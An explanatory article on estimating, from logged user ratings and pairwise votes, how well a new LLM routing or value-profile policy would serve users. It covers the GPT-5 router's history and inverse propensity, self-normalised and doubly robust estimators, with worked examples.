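# Learning which model or response to serve from logged human preferences: off-policy estimation and its failures

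## How services choose what to serve, and what their logs record

Services built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can usually answer one request in several ways. A small model is faster and costs less to run than a large one, but does worse on hard problems. Either can be made deferential or candid. A value-selection policy is a rule that maps a request, and whatever the service knows about the user, to the model, value profile or response to serve. Engineers can write this rule by hand or learn it from records of what earlier users liked.

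Learning which answer to serve from logged ratings raises a difficulty that medical statisticians, online advertisers and builders of recommendation systems met first. The records were made under an older rule, so they hold ratings only for the answers that rule served. To judge a new rule, the service has to infer how users would have rated answers they never saw. Statisticians call estimating the value of one rule, or policy, from records made under another off-policy evaluation. If the inference is wrong, a policy can seem to suit users well in the records but serve them worse in practice.

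### Models, value profiles and single responses

The coarsest choice is which model to use. A router reads the request and passes it to one of several models, which often have very different costs.

A finer choice is among value profiles, which are sets of values or manners of answering that a single model can adopt. ChatGPT has offered a simple version in which the user picks the profile. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from mid-2026, lists presets that include Friendly, Efficient, Professional and Candid. A service could also pick the profile for the user, giving one person gentle feedback on a business plan and another person blunt feedback.

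The case for having more than one profile comes from work on pluralism. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that training on human preferences usually fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. They defined three alternatives. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. A steerably pluralistic model answers a request in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a value or a school of thought. Somebody still has to decide which attribute to apply to which request, and that decision is a value-selection policy.

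At the finest level, the service chooses among single responses, delivering one of several drafts that a model writes. A router has a handful of models or a few hundred to choose from, and a profile selector has perhaps a few dozen profiles, but the drafts a model could write for one request are practically unlimited and rarely repeat.

### The GPT-5 router and what became of it

The best-known learned router arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's system card, the technical document accompanying the release, described GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on three signals from real use: when users switched models, how often they preferred the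 responses, and measured correctness. The first two signals record what users liked while an earlier version of the router was choosing the model. OpenAI planned to merge the models into one "in the near future".

In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) reported that many users complained that the router took away their control and models they were attached to. Within days, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for some subscribers and said it had fixed faulty routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman that perfecting a router can be as hard as building an Amazon-quality recommendation system. The comparison also applies to the data, because a recommender, like a router, learns mostly from people's reactions to what it has shown them.

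OpenAI then phased out the router for most individual users over about nine months, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On December 11, 2025, it removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, saying it wanted "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported, citing WIRED, that the change affected hundreds of millions of users, who would now get the fastest and cheapest model by default. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the automatic option for paying users into a configuration menu. In June, it let users turn off automatic switching from the Instant level to Medium. On September 14, it removed this switching from the Plus and Pro plans, keeping automatic switching only for safety purposes.

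In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a slider that lets users choose how much thought goes into an answer. Moving it up should feel like the same model taking more time, not like switching models, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. With GPT-6, released in ChatGPT that October, one model does power every level from Instant to Extra High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. So the merger promised in 2025 has largely happened for paying users of ordinary chat, but users now make the choice that the router used to make.

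OpenAI still uses automatic selection elsewhere in its products. In ChatGPT Business, the system can still add reasoning by itself while the user has Instant selected (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Business models and limits*). In November, Sood (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, would choose the model for each task themselves and could use several on one job.

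### Routers across the industry

While OpenAI was retreating from routing in its main chat product, other companies were buying and building routers. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) described a boom driven by concern about costs. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many models through one service, for more than 8 billion dollars. OpenRouter had 8 million users and 400 models in May. Meta was reportedly developing a rival called Switchboard, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, has its own router. Business customers can typically set a router's priorities, including cost, speed, performance and which providers they trust with their data.

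Many of these products need no user ratings. Cloudflare's Auto Router, released in public beta in October 2026, uses a classifier to score each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, then uses the scores to pick a model. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router had a success rate ten points lower than Claude Opus 5.5, a leading Anthropic model, at a third of the cost.

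The clearest deployed case of learning from logged preferences is Max, a router from Arena, the public site where visitors compare models' answers and vote. Arena launched it in February 2026, according to TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026). Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a router "powered by" more than five million of the site's votes that sends each prompt to the model most capable of handling it. (RouteLLM, a 2024 research router, learned from the same kind of votes.) Before the launch, Arena entered a version of Max in its own blind contests under a code name, and it ranked first on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1500. The votes that ranked Max therefore came from the same community as the votes behind it. Arena's *Multimodal Max*, which covers a later version that also handles images, notes that its comparisons reflect the models available when Arena last trained and evaluated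 the router. Arena updates Max periodically to include newer models.

### Selecting values by relevance

Research on choosing among value profiles has mostly not started from user ratings. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), for example, picks values by their relevance to the prompt. It starts with a pool of 31: ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, six dimensions of national culture, seven moral theories from utilitarianism to Ubuntu, four items from AI safety, and four values such as honor and karma that Western frameworks tend to leave out.

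VISPA scores each value $V$ against a prompt $x$ using an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and keeps the six values with the highest scores $g(x, V)$. It then generates a separate response for each value by steering the language model. At each of a range of layers, it adds a direction $v_V$ associated with the value to the internal state $h$, giving $h + \lambda_V v_V$, where $\lambda_V$ sets the strength. For Overton pluralism, a second model summarises all six responses. For steerable pluralism, the second model works from the response that best matches a requested value, so the choice is among individual responses.

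On a benchmark of health questions, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 as the combining model, VISPA's answers covered 35.9% of the relevant values, compared with 20.8% for the unmodified model. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, a method based on personas covered 44.3%, compared with VISPA's 36.5%. Zheng and colleagues got weaker results when they replaced the six relevant values with six random ones, so the selection step contributes to VISPA's performance.

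VISPA does not use user ratings in that selection step. The score $g(x, V)$ measures whether a value bears on the question, so two people who type the same words get the same six values. The pool contains toxicity and harmfulness alongside fairness and truthfulness, which a system could sensibly rank by relevance but hardly by desirability. VISPA therefore does not have to learn from old logs, but it also does not learn which perspective a particular user would find helpful. To learn that, a service has to serve people different profiles and record how they react.

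### What one record holds

Each record in a log used for off-policy estimation has four entries. The context $x$ is the request together with what the service knew about the user. The option $a$ is the model, profile or response it served. The outcome $y$ is what the service recorded afterward, which may be a thumbs-up, a vote, a switch to another model, or a check of whether the answer was correct. The propensity is the probability that the serving rule in use at the time would choose $a$ in context $x$.

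That rule is the logging policy, written $\pi_0$, so the propensity is $\pi_0(a \mid x)$. If a router always sends mathematics to its reasoning model, that model's propensity on a mathematics question is 1 and every other model's is 0. The logging policy includes everything that determines which response people get, whether or not engineers think of it as routing. When GPT-5 came out, users who had reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model. Where users pick from a menu, as in ChatGPT now, their habits are the logging policy, and the service has to estimate the propensity before it can record one.

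The target policy, written $\pi$, is the rule whose performance the service wants to know. Let $Y(a)$ stand for the outcome a request would have had if the service had answered it with option $a$. The policy value is the average outcome if the target policy served everyone:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid x]\Big]$$

To calculate a policy's value, we take each option's average outcome for each kind of request, weight it by how often the policy would serve that option, add the results, and then average over all requests.

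In an invented example, a service answers in either a deferential or a candid manner. Its logging policy picks between them at random, choosing deferential with probability 0.8 and candid with probability 0.2. The outcome is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

| Request | Option served | Propensity | Outcome if deferential | Outcome if candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a business plan | deferential | 0.8 | 1 | unknown |
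| Comment on a short story | candid | 0.2 | unknown | 1 |
| Suggest a soup recipe | deferential | 0.8 | 1 | unknown |
| Comment on a job application | deferential | 0.8 | 0 | unknown |

Each row records a person's rating of the one answer they received, so their rating of the alternative is unknown. The applicant who disliked the deferential comment might have liked a candid one, or might have disliked it more. Showing them the other answer afterward does not reliably supply the missing rating, because having read the first answer may affect how they rate the second. Even when a user switches models, which is one of the signals used to train the GPT-5 router, the switch is mainly evidence that the first answer disappointed them. It doesn't establish how they would have rated the other model's answer had they seen it first.

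Suppose half of all requests ask for comments on the user's work and half are everyday questions. Suppose also that the true approval rates for comments are 60% when deferential and 75% when candid, and that the rates for answers to everyday questions are 80% when deferential and 70% when candid. The logging policy's value is then 0.705. A target policy that is candid about people's work and deferential otherwise has a value of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.775, so switching to it would raise approval by seven percentage points. The service doesn't know any of the four approval rates. It can estimate 0.705 by averaging the outcomes in its log, because the log is a sample of what the logging policy does. No equally simple average gives 0.775, because for most requests for comments the log doesn't record whether the user would have approved of a candid response.

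### From logs to a claim about values

Suppose a service nevertheless produces an estimate, written $\hat V(\pi)$, and it comes out higher for a new policy than for the present one. The step from there to the claim that the new policy is better aligned with users is an argument with several premises:

1. The rating measures what matters to the user. When $y$ is higher, the answer has served that person's values better.
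2. Nothing hidden drove both the choice and the rating. Among requests with the same recorded context $x$, which option the service delivered is independent of the outcomes $Y(a)$ that the various options would have had.
3. The logs cover what the new policy would do. Wherever $\pi(a \mid x)$ is above zero, $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ is above zero too.
4. The estimate stays accurate after the best-looking policy has won. A service normally compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest $\hat V$, and for that winner $\hat V$ must still be close to the true $V$.
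5. Therefore the new policy serves users' values better than the old one.

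## Estimating the value of a policy that was never served

Suppose for now that ratings do measure what matters to users. The service still has to estimate $V(\pi)$ from a log that a different rule produced. The obvious method, averaging the ratings each option received and serving the option with the higher average, can go badly wrong, as a second invented example shows.

A service receives 1,000 requests. Half are everyday questions and half are contested ones, such as who was at fault in a family quarrel. Its old router sends everyday requests to a deferential profile and contested ones to a candid profile, each with probability 0.9, and does the opposite the rest of the time. If every count comes out exactly as expected, the log contains:

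| Request | Profile served | Propensity | Records | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | deferential | 0.9 | 450 | 405 | 0.90 |
| Everyday | candid | 0.1 | 50 | 46 | 0.92 |
| Contested | deferential | 0.1 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Contested | candid | 0.9 | 450 | 315 | 0.70 |

Users approved of 425 of the 500 deferential answers (0.85) and 361 of the 500 candid ones (0.722). But the candid profile had a slightly higher approval rate on everyday requests and a much higher one on contested requests. The deferential profile has the higher average only because the router sent it mostly everyday requests, which were easier.

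If the approval rates in the table are the true ones, always answering deferentially has a value of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65, and always answering candidly has a value of 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.81. The old router's value is 0.786, the average over the whole log. Someone who chose a policy by the raw averages would make every answer deferential and expect approval to rise from 0.786 to 0.85, but it would fall to 0.65.

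### Confounding by something the log records

The type of request affected both which profile the router chose and how people rated the answer, which makes it a confounder. When splitting the data by a confounder reverses a comparison, the reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had mostly used the less invasive procedure on small stones, which are easier to treat.

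The same thing happened in the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bottou and colleagues wanted to know how the top ad on a page affects clicks on the ad below it. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where Bing's model predicted a high click rate for the top ad, and on 6.2% of pages where it predicted a low one, so a strong top ad seemed to increase clicks on the second. The relation reversed when the researchers split the pages by the second ad's predicted click rate. Where that rate was low, users clicked the second ad on 4.8% of pages with a strong top ad and 5.1% of pages with a weak one. Where it was high, the figures were 15.6% and 18.1%. The most likely explanation is that people who are shopping click more on every ad, and that Bing's model also predicts higher click rates for their searches.

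Analysts can make the same mistake with language-model routers. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a router that sends harder queries to a larger model can make that model look worse than the smaller one. An analyst can correct for this if the log records how hard each query was, but it is much harder to correct for a confounder that the log doesn't record.

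### Potential outcomes

Statisticians call the quantities $Y(a)$ from the previous section potential outcomes, and use them to define what a correction should aim at. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, credit the idea to Jerzy Neyman, who used it for randomised experiments in 1923, and to Donald Rubin, who extended it to non-randomised studies in 1974. In these terms, off-policy evaluation is a missing-data problem, because the log shows only one potential outcome per request.

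Some questions about potential outcomes can't be answered from the log, however long it is. A quantity is identified if unlimited data from the same logging process, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. Estimation is the separate problem of approximating that value from the available data. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a language model that acts as a judge, scoring responses in place of a human, and favours long answers. If the service has no human ratings to compare with, scoring more responses only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

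Individual effects are generally not identified. Hernán and Robins (2024), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, imagine knowing both potential outcomes, with and without a heart transplant, for 20 relatives of Zeus. Ten would die with the transplant and ten without it, so its average effect is zero. But it would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. No real study could show these individual effects, because nobody both has the transplant and goes without it.

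In the example, candour raises approval of answers to contested questions from 0.40 to 0.70. This could happen if everyone who would approve of the deferential answer would also approve of the candid one. It could also happen if 60% of users approve only of the candid answer and 30% approve only of the deferential one. In the second case, switching to candour would replace an answer that 30% of the people who ask contested questions approve of with one they don't. The logs would be identical in both cases, and a randomised experiment that served each person one answer could not distinguish them either. The policy value $V(\pi)$ is an average, so it can be identified even when individual effects cannot, but a higher value does not mean that the new policy suits each user better.

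The estimate also concerns the past. Bottou and colleagues distinguish how a system will perform after a change from how it would have performed during the logging period if the change had already been in place. Logs help answer the second question. Using them to forecast performance requires assuming that future requests and users will resemble those in the log.

### What identification requires

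The value of a policy is identified under four conditions. $A$ denotes the option the service delivered, and $Y$ denotes the outcome it recorded.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the recorded option: if $A = a$, then $Y = Y(a)$. This sounds trivial, but it can fail when one label covers several different things. For Hernán and Robins, "heart transplant" is ambiguous if some surgeons are more skilled than others. When GPT-5 came out, a log that recorded only "GPT-5" would have mixed the full model with the smaller version that users got after reaching their limit. A profile called "candid" has the same problem if engineers rewrite its instructions halfway through the logging period. Random variation between the answers a model writes is less of a worry. It becomes part of what "candid" means, provided that the model keeps generating answers in the same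 way. (Statisticians also call an estimator consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow, which is an unrelated use of the word.)

The second condition is no interference, which means that a person's rating does not depend on what the service gave anyone else. Without it, $Y(a)$ would have no single value. Repeated requests from one person can also cause interference, since a harsh answer on Monday may change what the user asks on Tuesday and how they rate the reply. Bottou and colleagues found a similar effect in advertising, where each page of ads slightly changes a user's willingness to come back, and the combined changes become measurable after a few weeks. They still treated pages as isolated from one another, but recommended tracking other measures, such as human judgments of ad relevance, to catch gains that harm users.

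Ignorability is the earlier premise that, among requests with the same $x$, nothing hidden influenced both the choice and the rating. In the example, the router's choice depends only on the type of request and chance. The 50 people who got deferential answers to contested questions are therefore a random sample of everyone who asked one, and their approval rate is a fair estimate for the other 450. We cannot confirm ignorability from the log, because the ratings that would reveal a failure are the missing ones. Kang and Schafer call the assumption unrealistic in many applications, but adopt it as a benchmark because the methods they study depend on it.

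Finally, the logs must cover whatever the target policy would do, a condition called support. If the old router had sent every contested question to the candid profile, the logs would contain no ratings of deferential answers to those questions. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that every model has some chance of receiving every query, because its goal is to compare all the models on each query. Evaluating a single policy requires support only for the options that policy would use.

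With these conditions in place, identification takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid x, A = a] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, A = a]$$

The first equality is ignorability: people who received option $a$ are no different, given $x$, from people who did not. The second is consistency. Support ensures that records with $A = a$ exist for every context where the target policy would choose $a$. Everything on the right is an average of observable ratings. Call it $q(x,a)$. The policy value becomes

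$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)\Big]$$

### The direct method

The direct method follows this formula literally. The analyst fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the rating of any option in any context. They then average its predictions over what the target policy would choose for each of the $n$ requests in the log:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i, a)$$

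In the example, the model can be a table of the four approval rates. It predicts 0.92 for the always-candid policy on each of the 500 everyday requests and 0.70 on each of the 500 contested ones, which averages to 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.65 for the always-deferential policy. This method also corrects the kidney-stone figures, if stone size was the only confounder. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. Averaging each treatment's success rates over that mix gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures.

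Real requests do not come in two types, so the analyst has to fit a statistical model to text and user data, and the estimate is only as accurate as that model. A model that ignores the type of request predicts 0.85 for every deferential answer and 0.722 for every candid one, and the direct method then reproduces the original mistake. Even a sensible model may be most accurate for choices that the target policy would rarely make, because analysts usually fit it without regard to that policy, as Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. In the example, nine-tenths of the candid records are answers to contested questions, while an always-candid policy would answer contested and everyday questions equally often.

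### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects the logged ratings for how often the old router made each choice, so it doesn't need an outcome model. If the router gave a candid answer to only one in ten everyday requests, IPS counts each rating of those answers ten times.

The idea comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, estimated population totals from samples in which some units had a better chance of selection than others, by dividing each observation by its chance of selection. For a policy, each record gets an importance weight, the target policy's probability of the option divided by its propensity:

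$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = w(x_i, a_i), \qquad w(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

The always-candid policy gives probability 1 to candid answers and 0 to deferential ones. Candid records get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 on everyday requests and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 on contested ones, and deferential records get a weight of 0. The 46 everyday approvals count as 460 and the 315 contested approvals as 350, so the estimate is 810/1,000 = 0.81. For the always-deferential policy, the everyday approvals count as 405/0.9 = 450 and the contested approvals as 20/0.1 = 200, so the estimate is 650/1,000 = 0.65. Both IPS estimates match the true values, although the raw averages from the same log were misleading.

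IPS can also evaluate rules that answer different types of question differently. Suppose the service always did what the old router usually did, answering everyday questions deferentially and contested ones candidly. The IPS estimate is (405/0.9 + 315/0.9)/1,000 = 0.80, which is higher than the old router's 0.786 but slightly lower than the value for answering every question candidly.

To see why this works in general, take a single context $x$. The logging policy chooses option $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and the average rating is then $q(x,a)$. The expected value of a weighted rating is therefore

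$$\mathbb{E}[wY \mid x] = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a)$$

The propensities cancel, and averaging over contexts gives $V(\pi)$. IPS is therefore unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true value over many repetitions of the logging process. Without support, the sum on the left would omit options that the target policy uses. Ignorability is needed so that $q(x,a)$ equals $\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid x]$.

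Even when the estimator is right on average, a single estimate can be far off, because a small propensity produces a large weight and a few ratings can then change the result substantially.

The proof also assumes that the analyst knows the true propensities. A service that controls its router can record them as it serves each answer. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues call this "perfect logging" and say it is rare in complex systems such as web search. For instance, an outage that sends traffic to a backup model changes the real propensities without changing the recorded ones.

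When the options are whole responses rather than profiles, the weight is the ratio of two models' probabilities of writing the same text. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) computes it as $\exp\{\log p_{\pi}(a \mid x) - \log p_{\pi_0}(a \mid x)\}$, where each term is the log-probability of the full response under one model.

### Dividing by the weights

IPS can produce impossible estimates. In the earlier log of four requests, the only candid answer was a comment on a short story, which had a propensity of 0.2 and which the writer liked. For a policy that is always candid, this record has weight 1/0.2 = 5 and the other three have weight 0, so the estimated approval rate is 5/4, or 125%.

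Self-normalised IPS avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result is a weighted average of actual ratings, so it always stays within their range. For the four-request log it is 5/5 = 1, which is a possible value but still depends on one person's thumbs-up. *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments* (2025) traces the method to Trotter and Tukey's 1956 work on importance sampling. Survey statisticians call it the Hájek estimator.

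Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, point out a less obvious flaw in plain IPS: its estimate depends on where the rating scale starts. Suppose that by luck the router in the larger example gives candid answers to 60 everyday requests instead of the expected 50, and that 55 of those users approve. With approval scored as 1 and disapproval as 0, plain IPS gives (550 + 350)/1,000 = 0.90. If the same ratings are scored as 0 for approval and −1 for disapproval, the estimate becomes −0.20, which corresponds to an approval rate of 0.80. Self-normalised IPS gives an approval rate of 900/1,100 ≈ 0.818 on either scale, close to the true 0.81.

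Dividing by the average weight introduces a small bias, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The bias disappears as the log grows, because the average of $w_i y_i$ approaches $V(\pi)$ and the average weight approaches 1. The second limit follows from setting every rating to 1 in the IPS proof.

Analysts can also use that second fact as an easy test. Swaminathan and Joachims treat an average weight far from 1 as a warning that the estimate may be poor. In a real log, it can also mean that the recorded propensities are wrong. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which describes a test-bed of advertising records, stresses that IPS "requires accurate propensities" and proposes more general checks for systematic errors in logged data.

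### Combining a model with weights

The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and uses weighted ratings to correct the prediction's errors. With $\hat\pi_0$ for the propensities the analyst uses, which may differ from the true ones, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\big(y_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

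Dudík, Langford and Li brought this estimator to evaluating and learning policies from logs in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). They took its form from Cassel and colleagues (1976), and medical statisticians had developed related methods for incomplete data in the 1990s.

The name refers to a useful property: the estimator is right if either the outcome model or the propensities are right. To prove it, let $\Delta(x,a) = \hat q(x,a) - q(x,a)$ be the outcome model's error. For a given context, the prediction contributes $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,[q(x,a) + \Delta(x,a)]$ on average. A rating differs from its prediction by $-\Delta(x,a)$ on average, and the logging policy produces such a rating with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$. Adding the two parts gives an expected value of

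$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a \mid x)}\right)\Delta(x,a)$$

The first sum is the policy's true value, and the second is the bias. The bias is zero if either the outcome model is correct, which makes $\Delta$ zero everywhere, or the propensities are correct, which makes the bracket zero everywhere. The proof assumes that $\hat q$ and $\hat\pi_0$ do not depend on the records under evaluation. Analysts can meet this condition by fitting both on one part of the log and evaluating on another. Otherwise the outcome model partly overfits the ratings under evaluation, and its errors look smaller than they are.

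Suppose an analyst evaluating the always-candid policy has a crude outcome model that predicts a 0.75 chance of approval for every answer. The 50 candid answers to everyday questions got 46 approvals, 8.5 more than the 37.5 predicted. The 450 candid answers to contested questions got 315, 22.5 fewer than the 337.5 predicted. Dividing by the correct propensities turns the surplus into 8.5/0.1 = 85 and the shortfall into 22.5/0.9 = 25. The net correction is (85 − 25)/1,000 = 0.06, which raises the estimate from 0.75 to 0.81.

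Suppose the outcome model is correct, but the analyst wrongly believes that the router tossed a fair coin and sets every propensity to 0.5. The predictions give 0.81. The surplus and the shortfall are both zero, so their incorrect weights do not change the estimate.

With both the flat prediction and the fair-coin propensities, every candid record has a weight of 2. The correction is 2 × (8.5 − 22.5)/1,000 = −0.028, and the estimate is 0.722, the same as the raw average.

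| Outcome model | Propensities | Prediction | Correction | DR estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| flat 0.75 | correct | 0.75 | +0.06 | 0.81 |
| correct | all 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| flat 0.75 | all 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.028 | 0.722 |

The estimate matches the raw average because half of the answers in the log are candid, so weights of 2 on those records average exactly 1 over the log. Any flat prediction then cancels out, leaving the plain average of the candid ratings. An analyst who overlooked the type of request would naturally make both errors, fitting one approval rate for each profile and noticing that the router used each profile half the time. Testing whether the average weight is 1 over the whole log wouldn't reveal the mistake, which shows up only within each type of request, where the average weight is 0.2 for everyday questions and 1.8 for contested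 ones.

### When both components are a little wrong

In practice, neither the outcome model nor the estimated propensities are likely to be exactly right, so the size of the bias matters more than the guarantee. When both errors are small, the bias is even smaller, because the bias formula multiplies them. If the outcome model is off by 0.10 on average and the ratio of true to estimated propensity stays within 10% of 1, the bias is at most 0.01.

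But multiplying can also increase the error. In the last row of the table, the DR estimate is off by 0.088, while the flat prediction alone is off by 0.06. The risk is greatest when propensities are small. If the true propensity is 0.05 and the analyst estimates 0.01, the bracket in the bias formula equals −4, so the correction reverses the sign of the outcome model's error and makes it four times as large.

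Kang and Schafer tested doubly robust methods on simulated survey data in which half the responses were missing. The true average was 210, but the average among people who responded was 200. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the four variables that determined the responses. A standard outcome model fitted to those versions looked fine and explained 81% of the variation in one sample. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model, and the propensity model did about as well. None of the doubly robust methods they tried beat simply predicting the missing values with the outcome model, even though any practical advantage of having two chances to be nearly right should have shown up here. They concluded that in some settings "two wrong models are not better than one".

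*Comment* (2007), a reply to Kang and Schafer, defines a doubly robust estimator by its behaviour in large samples when at least one of the models is correct. Defenders of the method can therefore answer that the theory guarantees nothing when both are wrong. That is a fair reading, but it is little help to an analyst who has two plausible models and cannot tell whether either is correct.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues got much better results in a setting closer to a router's log. They took nine public classification datasets with known labels and turned them into logs by choosing a label at random for each item and hiding whether any other label would have been correct. They could then compare each estimate with the policy's true value. The direct method had a large bias because its linear outcome model fitted poorly. IPS and DR were both unbiased, and DR had the smaller typical error.

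The main difference is that Dudík, Erhan and colleagues knew the propensities exactly, because they chose the labels themselves, whereas Kang and Schafer's analyst had to estimate them from misleading variables. A service that randomises its router and records the probabilities also knows its propensities, so it can use DR with even a poor outcome model and lose only precision. A service whose users pick from a menu has to estimate them, and it should not assume that adding these estimates to a decent outcome model will help.

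Tsiourvas and colleagues applied the DR estimator to language-model routing. Their logs record, for each query, the quality and cost of the one model that answered it. They use DR to estimate how useful each of the other models would have been, defined as quality minus a penalty for cost, and then train a router on the completed data. In their experiments, the new router made substantially worse choices when training ignored how the old router chose models. The method assumes that the recorded query contains everything that influenced both the old router's choice and the outcome. Frauen and colleagues list whether this holds for routing as an open question.

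## Logs of pairwise comparisons

The estimators described so far need a rating for each answer, but many preference logs instead record which of two answers a person preferred. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), for example, visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them or press "tie" or "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply one grading scale.

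Unlike a single rating, a comparison records how one person judged two answers to the same request. But if the person only votes for the better answer, the log doesn't show whether either was good.

The logged action is now a pair of options $(a, b)$, so the propensity is the probability of showing that pair. If a service draws two answers independently from its logging policy, it shows $a$ first and $b$ second with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)\,\pi_0(b \mid x)$. Two different answers that each have a probability of 0.1 are compared only 2% of the time, counting both orders. Arena picks the pair itself, so it can record the probability. Chiang and colleagues used inverse propensity scoring to estimate how often each model beats each of the others, dividing every vote by the probability of showing its pair.

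The outcome is also relative. It is 1 if the person prefers $a$ to $b$, and 0 if not. Its average depends on both options, so an option no longer has a value until we specify what it is compared with.

### Win rates and opponents

Suppose a model wins 80% of its comparisons with a weak rival and 40% of those with a strong one. If 90% of its logged comparisons were with the weak rival, its overall win rate is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 76%. If the comparisons were split evenly, it would be 60%. A better model wins 85% and 45% of its comparisons with the same two rivals, but if 90% of its logged comparisons were with the strong one, its overall win rate is only 49%.

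Importance weights correct for an uneven mix of opponents in the log. For example, a model might win 720 of 900 comparisons against a weak rival and 40 of 100 against a strong one. To estimate its win rate against an even mix of the two, each win over the weak rival gets weight 0.5/0.9 and each win over the strong one gets weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimated win rate is (400 + 200)/1,000 = 60%.

Someone still has to choose the mix of rivals. Averaging over all rivals with equal weight gives a Borda score. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate this and other ranking targets with flexible machine-learning models. The first model's Borda score is 60%. If the site adds a second weak rival identical to the existing one, the score rises to 67%, although the first model has not changed.

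### Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce

The Bradley–Terry model avoids choosing a mix by giving each option a single score $r(x,a)$ and assuming that the scores determine every comparison:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing.

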